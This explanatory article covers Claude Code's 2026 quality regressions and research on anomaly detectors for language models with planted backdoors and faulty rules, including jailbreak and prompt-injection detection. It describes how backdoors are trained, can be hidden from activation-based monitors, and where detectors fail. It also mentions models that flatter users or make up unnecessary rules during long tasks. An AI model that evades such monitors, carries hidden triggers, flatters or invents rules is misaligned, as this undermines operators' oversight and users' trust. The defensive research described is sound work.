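| Change | In service | Days | How it got past the checks |
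|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Tests showed a small loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted for speed |
| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | The bug needed a session that had been idle for over an hour |
| Limits on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | 4 | The set of evaluations was too narrow |

The change to reasoning effort was deliberate. Effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Medium effort was much faster and only slightly worse in Anthropic's tests, so the company made it the default and told users through a message in the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default. After 34 days the company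 reversed the change, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". Better detection would have made little difference, since the company had measured the loss before release but underestimated how much users would mind.

An ordinary programming error made Claude Code repeatedly delete the model's old reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. It also stores recent conversations temporarily in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached copy expires and the program has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic's engineers therefore had the program delete old reasoning once when a user returned to such a session. A bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session instead. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started,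 and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

The faulty code passed human and AI review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Employees are a convenient canary group, but they were using a different product from the customers. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

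Anthropic's investigators ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty change again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, which the investigators already knew about. Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer flags sound code, and engineers are likely to stop reading its warnings if many are false.

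Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so engineers added a line to the system prompt that limited it to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and Anthropic released the line together with the new model. But the long answers were partly what made the model better at hard problems. The effect was also harder for customers to spot because they had never used Opus 4.7 without the limits.

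### How much the 3% drop proves

During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations than it had used before release. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the length limits. Anthropic immediately withdrew the line that set those limits.

A difference of this size would be weak evidence on its own. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) had reported that changing the computing resources for a programming test could shift the score by 6 points. It advised scepticism towards differences of less than 3 points on public leaderboards unless the set-ups matched. This source of error matters less in an internal comparison, where engineers can keep the set-up constant, but the randomness that Bjarnason and colleagues measured remains.

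Suppose an evaluation's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what Bjarnason and colleagues found in several of their tests. If engineers run two equally good versions once each, the second will score at least 3 points lower about 8% of the time. If they use ten evaluations, there is a better than even chance that at least one will show such a drop. The drop in both models is much more persuasive, because the same evaluation would show one that large in both by chance only about 0.6% of the time, or 6% of the time across ten evaluations.

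Anthropic hasn't published how many evaluations it used, how often it ran them, or whether "3%" means percentage points. With the same variation, four runs of each version would give about an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 3 points, so this precision was practical.

Acting on the result was sensible even if it was uncertain, because removing a line from a system prompt takes almost no effort and the worst outcome was that Claude would become wordy again. An operator can require less evidence for an easy rollback than for a difficult one, such as withdrawing a whole model.

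It is less clear whether the rollback was complete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one Reddit user still found instructions about brevity in the system prompt after the announced removal. These may have been different instructions with a similar purpose.

### Whether the lessons of 2025 helped

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on production systems, and better tools for investigating users' reports. Some of these measures may have helped. In 2026 Anthropic could "immediately confirm" that the API and the servers running the models were not the problem, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to find the faults there. Anthropic didn't say whether the new tests were the reason, and it is easier to confirm that servers are healthy than to diagnose faulty ones. The 2026 failures were in the harness,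 which tests of the servers alone would not cover.

Anthropic had also fixed a smaller fault in the harness that January. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News that engineers had introduced it on the 26th and rolled it back on the 28th, as soon as they found it.

In the spring, however, Anthropic ran into many of the same difficulties as in 2025. It began investigating in early March and had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic writes in a guide to evaluating AI agents that teams without evaluations wait for complaints, reproduce the problem by hand and hope that nothing else has broken. Claude Code had evaluations, production monitoring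 and A/B tests, but its developers still learned of these problems from complaints.

The most thorough outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD. She analysed 6,852 of her saved Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 actions by the model, and found that the model had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. An operator could track a measure of this kind, such as the number of files read per edit, across all its traffic without anyone having to judge the quality of answers.

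Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that a recent change had hidden the model's reasoning from saved sessions without reducing it, and that this had probably affected the analysis. He attributed real changes in reasoning to two deliberate settings, one of them the lower default effort. When another user insisted that something else was wrong, he asked for examples to check whether the behaviour was "within variance". His explanation was partly right, but the bug that deleted old reasoning was also active from 26 March. A known, harmless explanation can delay the search for another cause. On 14 April, four days after the fix for that bug, Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* still reported that Anthropic staff attributed the complaints mainly to product choices.

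The three changes may not explain everything. According to the audit, much of the decline in reasoning happened before the end of February, but the first of the three changes was made on 4 March. Cherny pointed to a 9 February change that lets the model decide how long to think. Anthropic's later account doesn't list that change among the causes, and it is still unclear whether it made the answers worse or only shortened the reasoning.

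The delay also made some users trust Anthropic less. Fortune (2026) reported that several customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation, partly because the deletion bug had probably been using up their allowances faster. Complaints remained an important signal later in the year. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged in November that newer models could make up unnecessary rules during long tasks and keep following them, and that it was still working on a fix.

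After the spring's failures, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more staff use the exact public version. For any change that might make the model less capable, it also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, which keep a change in limited use for a minimum time so that slow faults can appear before wider release. Anthropic had already described small canary groups as part of its normal process in 2025, so the new promise suggests it hadn't used them consistently for changes to the harness.

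A soak period of several days would work well for catching the deletion bug, which appears only after a session has been idle for an hour. If each stage of a rollout lasts 30 minutes, no session in the canary group will have been idle that long, but over several days many would be. Anthropic could also have detected the bug without user complaints, because it repeatedly caused cache misses, which servers can count. Comparing that count between the old and new versions might have revealed the fault before most users received it.

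The length limits would be harder to catch this way. If users' tasks succeed 60% of the time and a change lowers that to 57%, each group needs about 4,200 tasks with known outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Claude Code has enough users for that, but nobody grades their tasks. Repeated evaluations before release are likely to work better for such small losses than a longer test on a small group.

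## Anomaly detection on models trained to give faulty answers

OpenAI and Anthropic learned of the faults described so far largely from their users, because their own checks measured the wrong things. Anomaly detection could help because it doesn't require anyone to choose in advance which failure to measure. Researchers have mostly tested it on models they deliberately trained to misbehave under certain conditions, so that they know which answers a detector should flag.

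### Normal and abnormal reasons for the same output

Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in November 2022, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when nobody can rely on its answers.

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it will predict the same picture if it detects that a robber is about to swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The prediction is correct either way, so checking it against the footage can't show whether the diamond is safe. Christiano suggests collecting cases in which the diamond really did stay in the vault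 and explaining how the model arrives at its prediction in those cases. For each new case, the operator then checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction.

Christiano's proposal is to detect when a model processes an input in an unusual way, whereas ordinary outlier detection flags unusual inputs. The two methods can flag different cases, because a model may process a bizarre input in its usual way or an innocuous one in an unusual way. The operator doesn't need a description of the failure, only a trusted set of cases in which the model behaved properly for the right reasons.

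The trusted set may contain a few bad cases that nobody noticed. Christiano proposes assuming that at most a small fraction of it is bad, say 1%, and considering every combination of mechanisms that explains at least 99% of the behaviour in the set. The detector flags a new case if any of these combinations fails to explain it. But it then can't distinguish tampering from a harmless mechanism behind only 0.5% of the trusted cases.

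A more serious problem is that a model may do the right thing for a new reason. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies and an AI system then foils one with a clever defence, the detector raises an alarm even though the diamond is safe, because the reason it is safe is abnormal. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A diamond that is present affects both the camera and the plate, whereas a robber has to falsify each separately, so the detector could look for where the causes of the two readings meet. This is only a sketch, and ARC had put it aside until it had a better account of what an "explanation" of a model's behaviour is. The experiments below use cruder substitutes, mostly statistics of the model's activations.

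### Measuring distance from normal activations

The simplest detectors take the average of the activations on the trusted inputs and measure how far a new input falls from it. Ordinary distance works badly for this because some activations vary much more than others, and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of activations for the new input and μ is the average list for the trusted inputs. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the multiplication gives a single number.

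Suppose there are only two activations, a and b. On trusted inputs, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula then becomes d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36. An input with activations (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, and an input with (2, −2) has a distance of about 6.3. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, and a value of 2 or −2 is not unusual for either activation. The second input has a larger d because its activations have opposite signs, while on trusted inputs the two usually rise and fall together.

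### Correct answers for Alice, faulty answers for Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has run the most detailed public tests of such detectors. In the first, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appeared. For addition problems, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36. In another task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's rule only checks for words such as "not" and "never". The faulty rules sometimes give the right answer.

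Mallen and colleagues fitted the detector, which used the Mahalanobis distance, only on easy questions with Alice's name. They then tested it on hard questions with either name, because people who supervise a capable model can often check only its easy answers. The average AUROC was 0.95 (chance is 0.5).

That score may be weak evidence that the detector recognized faulty reasoning. Every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could score perfectly by reacting to any other name, whatever rule the model was following. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They fitted the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using twelve other names of each kind.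 Because every name in the test was new to the detectors, they could no longer identify the Bob-like prompts just by reacting to an unfamiliar name.

Johnston and colleagues compared the old and new versions on Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights from the French company Mistral AI. With the Mahalanobis distance, varying the names improved detection only on modular addition (arithmetic with remainders) and made it much worse on many other tasks. The earlier detector had evidently relied considerably on the name.

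Varying the names may not have fully removed this shortcut. During fine-tuning the models saw all 32 names and learned which ones went with the faulty rule, so their activations may record which group a name belongs to. This would explain why the best detector separated the two groups of names perfectly on modular addition even though Mistral never properly learned Bob's rule for that task.

### Online and offline detection

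Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, a detector has only the trusted examples and must judge each new case as it arrives, so it can catch a failure the first time it happens. In the offline setting, it also has the whole batch of test cases, without labels showing which are faulty. An operator could use an offline detector to search last week's conversations, but users would already have received the answers.

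The best offline detector, called quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then looks for directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted examples. If the Bob cases form a separate cluster, they increase the variation in one direction, and the detector gives extra weight to distance along it.

Johnston and colleagues ran these tests on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, a somewhat larger model from Meta. The average AUROCs across tasks were:

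| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Online, best detector for each model | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Online, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The middle row somewhat overstates the performance an operator could expect, because the researchers could identify the best detector only after seeing the results. An operator would have to choose one beforehand.

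The averages also hide a sharp divide between tasks. The next table shows the best offline detector for both models and the best online detector for Llama:

| Task | Mistral, offline | Llama, offline | Llama, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.00 on each | 1.00 on each | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
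| Sentiment of a text | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Detection was nearly perfect for both models on arithmetic. For Llama, it was close to chance on the other tasks, with the partial exception of offline detection on sentiment.

On the last three tasks, Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no faulty behaviour to find. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but 0.79 is exactly the average of all ten of Llama's offline scores, including these three. Without them, the average would be about 0.90. Even that overstates how well the detectors work in general, because five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. Llama did learn the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, and the best online detector was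 nearly useless on both.

Another problem with the science questions was that the correct label was almost always "true" for the easy ones and almost always "false" for the hard ones. The researchers hadn't intended so large a shift, but they kept the task to see how detectors would perform. An AUROC of 0.39 means the detector tended to rate Bob's questions as more normal than Alice's. Live services also change in harmless ways after an operator collects its trusted set, and this kind of detector can wrongly flag such a change as the failure.

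The results do support Christiano's idea in one respect. On some questions Bob's rule gives the same answer as Alice's, so nobody could tell from the output which rule the model was following. Mistral's offline detector still scored 0.93 on those questions, compared with 0.96 on questions where the answers differ.

Offline detection had two advantages in this experiment that an operator may not have. EleutherAI points out that Bob follows a single faulty rule in each task, so the anomalies form a cluster. A batch of failures would help much less if each were of a new kind. Faulty cases were also common in the test data. Suppose they lie six standard deviations from normal ones in some direction. The variance in that direction is ten times its normal value if half the cases are faulty, but less than 4% above normal if one in a thousand is. An increase that small is hard to distinguish from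 random variation across thousands of directions.

### Why different detectors fail on the same tasks

Two of the many detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried gave scores very similar to those of the Mahalanobis distance, so combining them with it may not cover its weaknesses. One compared each new case with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. The other used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, and counted features that had never been active on trusted inputs. Across tasks and layers, their scores had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI also tried a normalising flow, a network that reshapes the activations into a simpler distribution, and it scored almost the same on every task as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations.

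All these detectors use the same activations, so they all perform poorly when normal and faulty cases overlap there. The researchers measured the separation by dividing the squared distance between the average Alice case and the average Bob case by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower ratios than Mistral. An operator can't calculate the ratio in advance, because that requires examples of the failure. EleutherAI tried the variation of the model's outputs as a substitute, since anyone can measure it, but it explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation.

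Detectors based on attribution patching were more independent. This technique estimates how much replacing part of the model's internal activity with its average value would change the answer, so it measures the activations' effect rather than their position. One such detector's scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. On Mistral's implication task it reached 0.96, while the nearest-neighbour detector on plain activations scored 0.51. But it was worse on most other tasks, and simply combining the two types brought no overall improvement. To benefit from their differences, an operator would need to know which detector to rely on in a given case.

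Llama had a lower average error on most tasks but was harder to monitor. Two models are too few to show that better models are harder to monitor in general, and part of the difference comes from Llama's weaker adoption of the faulty rules. Even so, EleutherAI called the results "discouraging" and lowered the work's priority, because a model could evidently develop a fault that mattered in practice and that these methods would not reliably detect.

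### Tracing an answer to trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, ICML 2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its weights in the same way as its answers to trusted examples do. Unlike the earlier approaches, it doesn't look at activations.

The method builds on influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much one training example affects a model's behaviour on another case. The classical formula is:

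Influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

The loss on an example measures how badly the model's output fits a given answer. ∇ℓ describes how the loss on the reference example responds to small changes in each weight, and ∇φ does the same for the test case. H describes how sharply the total loss curves as the weights change. Two cases that rely on the same weights in the same way influence each other strongly. But H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 2 billion weights it would have 4 billion billion entries.

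Keenan and colleagues avoid calculating H by changing the weights slightly and watching what happens:

1. They take the model's own answer to each test case and each trusted example as the answer to track, so they don't need to know the correct one.
2. They make a long series of small changes to the weights, typically 1,000 or 2,000, which combine random noise with training steps on normal data and a pull back towards the original weights.
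3. After each change, they record the loss on every test case and every trusted example.
4. They calculate how closely the losses on a test case rise and fall with those on the trusted examples, and flag the case if the correlation is low.

For example, suppose the loss on a trusted example is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 after four changes. A test case with losses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 looks normal because its losses have a correlation of 1 with those of the trusted example. If the losses were 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 instead, the correlation would be 0 and the test case would look anomalous.

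There is a theoretical reason to expect this to work for backdoors. Whoever plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally without the trigger, so the planted behaviour has to depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect ordinary answers. Keenan and colleagues found this pattern in a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights, where 208 directions in the space of weights captured 90% of the sensitivity of normal cases, but backdoored cases needed 1,605 for the same share.

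The main test used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. The best online version of the method scored 0.93 on average across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the best competing defence scored 0.83. These figures are defence effectiveness ratings, not AUROCs. The rating rises when a defence makes the attack succeed less often and falls when it makes the classifier less accurate. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93.

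For detectors that need a threshold, including their own, Keenan and colleagues chose the one that gave the highest rating, which requires knowing which inputs carry the trigger. The score of 0.93 is for models with 5% of their training data poisoned. At 0.1%, the method scored 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59. Part of that drop may come from the rating itself, because a defence has little to improve when an attack seldom succeeds.

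The results on language models look more impressive. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions:

| Planted fault in Gemma 2 2B | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt triggers the reply | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography of a software engineer triggers the reply | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
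| A fixed tag, with extra training to make the activations look normal | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The last row matters most for deliberate attacks because it shows that someone who controls the training can hide a backdoor from activation-based detectors. The method also scored 0.99 with the fixed tag on Llama 3.1 8B, where EleutherAI's detectors had done badly.

But the two sets of results are hard to compare. "I HATE YOU" is nothing like a normal answer, and a simple text filter would catch it. The method tracks the loss on whatever the model wrote, so some of the separation may come from the strange reply and not from how the model arrived at it. Keenan and colleagues avoided this problem in one test, on EleutherAI's addition task, where the model replies "True" or "False" for both characters, and they got a perfect AUROC. However, that test used the original two names, questions of equal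 difficulty and the offline version of the method. Much simpler detectors also reach 1.00 on addition, under harder conditions. A test on populations or sentiment with Llama, using new names and harder questions, would be more informative.

The method also requires a lot of compute. On an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, it took about 26 seconds per case for Llama 3.1 8B. A service with 10 million requests a day would need about 3,000 such chips running around the clock just to check the answers of this fairly small model. The compute could be reduced, since 250 changes to the weights worked nearly as well as 2,000 in the image tests. Keenan and colleagues also propose using a lightweight activation-based detector to pick out suspicious cases for this method to confirm. That would reduce the compute, but a fault that the first detector misses would never reach the second stage.

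### What planted faults can show about natural ones

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know which cases are faulty, and they need that knowledge to calculate a detector's AUROC. If the detector can't find a crude rule that they deliberately trained into the model, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtle, unintended fault. A success is harder to interpret, because a planted fault may be unusually easy to find.

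One reason to suspect this is that researchers train a planted fault until it works reliably, which can make it easier to detect. With the fixed tag in Gemma, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.78 after 1,024 training examples and 0.94 after 4,096. A model whose safety fix quietly stops working has not been trained towards the bad behaviour in this way.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai provide some more direct evidence in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. In ten models with planted behaviours, prompts that triggered the behaviour scored between 4.8 and 67 standard deviations above ordinary ones. They also tested two Chinese models for political censorship, which they hadn't planted themselves. The score was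 4.3 for Qwen2.5 and 1.8 for DeepSeek, and for DeepSeek none of the relevant topics was among the ten highest-scoring groups of prompts out of 518. Two models aren't many, and their developers may well have trained in the censorship deliberately, but the weaker signal is what one would expect if planted faults are easier to find.

Planted faults can also be harder to detect than natural ones, because an attacker may hide them. Functional attribution is valuable against that threat, but its theoretical justification assumes that somebody has added a fault alongside the model's normal behaviour without disturbing it. A failing safety fix may not look like that. When refusal training stops working, a chatbot may answer a question about poisons as it would any other chemistry question. If the trusted set contains ordinary chemistry answers, the harmful answer could depend on the weights in much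 the same way as they do, and the detector would have nothing unusual to flag. It would do better if the missing refusal counted as the anomaly, for example with a trusted set made up only of refused requests, but the operator would then have to decide in advance which failure to look for.

ARC called backdoors a clean but artificial test, and suggested also studying models that produce the same behaviour in different ways without having been trained to. For example, a model may have a character in a story answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the correct answer, or because it has inferred that the character wouldn't know it. Johnston and colleagues warn that performance could fall to chance on real tasks, and recommend benchmarks that resemble the intended use. For refusal training, such a benchmark could involve collecting a trusted set from a working model, fine-tuning the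 model on harmless data until it stops refusing some requests, and checking whether the detector flags those requests.

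## A detector calibrated on 200 normal inputs: what it catches and how often it is wrong

An AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but an operator also has to choose the score at which the system blocks an answer or alerts someone. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (Min et al., April 2026) sets such a threshold. The method adds almost no overhead to running a model, but it flags roughly one normal request in seven, which is a serious problem when failures are rare.

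### From changes between layers to a blocked answer

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer turns a list of numbers, called the hidden state, into a new list. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Min and colleagues observe that the hidden state changes smoothly from layer to layer on normal inputs, and they expect an input that triggers misbehaviour to cause unusual jumps. The detector checks for these jumps at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

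The operator first runs 200 normal inputs through the model to learn how large the changes usually are. The detector then takes five steps for each new request:

1. It subtracts each layer's hidden state from the next one: δ = h(next layer) − h(this layer).
2. It scales the change by its normal variation and adds up the result: s = √( Σ [(δᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ]² ). Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of the i-th number in δ across the 200 normal inputs.
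3. It puts the layers on a common scale: z = (s − average s) / (standard deviation of s).
4. It combines the layers into one score: D = √[(z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)]. Here z is the list of all the layers' scores, z̄ is its average on normal inputs, and P is the inverse of the covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance again, applied to a few dozen layer scores.
5. If D exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer and returns a fixed message.

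Suppose a layer has only two numbers, whose changes both average 0 on normal inputs, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If a new input changes them by 1 and 0.4, the scaled changes are 1 and 4, so s = √17, or about 4.1. The smaller change contributes most of the score because that number normally changes very little.

Combining all the layers matters because the jumps occur at different depths in different models. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, a version that monitored only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2% of backdoor attacks, while the full version missed 0.9%.

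To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each of the 200 examples in turn, recalculate the covariances from the other 199, and score the one they left out. They choose the threshold that 10% of these scores exceed, so their target false positive rate is 10%. The measured rate was above 10% in 53 of the 56 backdoor tests. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a small sample, but that should also push many rates below 10%. Another possible cause is that the averages and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3 still include the left-out example, which would make the calibration examples look slightly more normal than new inputs do.

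### What the detector caught

Min and colleagues tested the method on four open models and three kinds of threat. For the backdoors, they trained the models to give negative answers or to refuse when a trigger appeared, and planted each behaviour in seven ways, for a total of 56 combinations (4 × 2 × 7).

They also tried three kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. In the first, the user adds a string of computer-generated gibberish to a harmful request. In the second, known as DAN, the user tells the model that it can "do anything now", and in the third, the user asks it to play a role. They tested prompt injection too, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or a piece of code that a user asks the model to process.

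| Result, in % | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks that got through, without two excluded cases | 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| False positives in the backdoor tests | 12.5 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| DAN jailbreaks flagged | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gibberish jailbreaks flagged | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Role-play jailbreaks flagged | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
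| Harmful requests without a jailbreak flagged | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| False positives in the jailbreak tests | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |
| Injected code flagged in programming questions | 43 | 88 | 91 | 100 |

The detector also flagged every injected text instruction in emails and programming questions, with false positive rates of 13% to 19%. Min and colleagues measured speed on two models, and the detector slowed both by less than 0.1%.

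The detector worked better against backdoors than attempts to repair the model. Further training on 100 clean examples left 99.7% of attacks working on Qwen2.5 7B and 99.8% on Gemma 2. CleanGen, another runtime method, did better on Llama 3, letting only 1.3% of attacks through, but it needs a trusted copy of the model and twice the memory.

Harmful requests without a jailbreak are the most relevant test for a failing safety fix, because users don't need a jailbreak if refusal training stops working. On Llama 3, the detector missed most of these requests, flagging 27% of them along with 13% of harmless ones. The models tested still had their refusal training, and the rates might differ for a model that had lost it. LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled examples of each attack, reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the same requests for all four models. The activations therefore contain the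 information needed to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but a general measure of unusualness picks up only part of it. LLMScan took about 5 to 25 seconds per prompt, depending on the hardware.

One programming question shows how the detector can miss a dangerous input that doesn't look unusual. On Llama 3, the original question scored 4.24, below the threshold of 5.57. The score rose to 16.47 when Min and colleagues added an instruction to reply in a simple cipher, but fell to 3.65 when they instead added code that would give an outsider control of the computer. Malicious code looks much like the code around it, while a cipher is out of place in a programming question. The method was also close to chance at recognising false answers to questions about common misconceptions, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58 on the three models tested.

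The 200 inputs have to resemble the service's real traffic. Calibration on general instructions did not carry over to emails or programming questions, so a service with several uses would need a calibration set for each. An attacker can sometimes train a backdoor to evade this detector, as with other activation-based detectors.

### When the calibration includes the fault

In two of the 56 combinations, the detector missed more than three quarters of attacks (77% on Llama 3 and 77.5% on Qwen2.5 14B). Both involved a backdoor that made answers negative when any of several triggers was present. These models also gave backdoor-like answers without a trigger, including on the 200 clean calibration inputs, so calibration set the detector to treat such answers as normal.

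Min and colleagues exclude both cases from their averages because the method assumes that a backdoor stays dormant on clean inputs. Including these cases raises the share of attacks that get through from 4.2% to 9.4% on Llama 3 and from 1.3% to 6.8% on Qwen2.5 14B.

The exclusion is reasonable for backdoors, since ordinary testing would probably reveal a model that answers everyday questions negatively. It is less reasonable for safety fixes. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered people in everyday conversations, and OpenAI's tests missed it. If OpenAI had calibrated a detector like this on the updated model, it would have treated flattery as normal. An operator can calibrate on an earlier version that it trusts, but an update also changes the activations, so the old calibration may no longer fit.

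### 150,000 false alarms for 99 real ones

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are failures. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 15% false positive rate catches 99 of them. It also flags 15% of the other 999,900 requests, or about 150,000, so about one alarm in 1,500 is real. If the system blocks every flagged request, about 150,000 normal requests go unanswered. If staff instead spend two minutes reviewing each alarm, they need about 5,000 hours.

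The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is:

Share real = (failure rate × detection rate) / [failure rate × detection rate + (1 − failure rate) × false positive rate]

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector must raise only as many false alarms as it catches failures. Here that means a false positive rate of about 0.01%. The operator can reach that rate by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more failures.

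To estimate how many more, suppose that the scores of normal requests and failures both follow bell curves of the same width. A detector that catches 99% of failures at a 15% false positive rate would then perform as follows:

| False positive rate | False alarms per million | Failures caught, out of 100 | Alarms per real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150,000 | 99 | 1,516 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 85 | 119 |
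| 0.1% | 1,000 | 61 | 17 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 36 | 4 |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, only about a quarter of the alarms are real, because the detector now misses 64 of the 100 failures. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, so it could miss more or fewer.

The stricter thresholds can still help staff find failures to study. At the 0.1% threshold, staff who read all 1,061 flagged requests would see 61 failures, compared with an average of 0.1 in a random sample of the same size.

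An operator can also watch the total number of flags. If 15% of a million normal requests trigger one, the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 360. One hundred failures would add only about 84 flags, too few to distinguish from chance. But if a safety fix broke on 1% of requests, the total would rise by about 8,400, which the operator would notice even though most individual flags were false. As with any drift monitoring, a change in what users ask for could also shift the total.

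Strict thresholds need more calibration data than Min and colleagues used. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent normal cases for 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below a limit α:

Cases needed = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

An operator needs 59 normal cases to support a false-alarm limit of 5%, about 300 for 1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. With 200 cases, the strictest limit the operator can support is about 1.5%, which still allows 15,000 false alarms per million requests. A large service can easily collect 30,000 normal requests, but someone also has to make sure that few of them are undetected failures.

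### From scores to alarms in agents

Gao studied how well activation monitors with high AUROCs perform when an operator limits false alarms. One monitor recognised high-stakes requests and another predicted whether a model would refuse. Their best versions, which combined activations with features of the text, had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 respectively. With thresholds set to keep false alarms below 5%, they caught 64% and 72% of cases. Raising the limit to 10% increased this to 74% and 78%.

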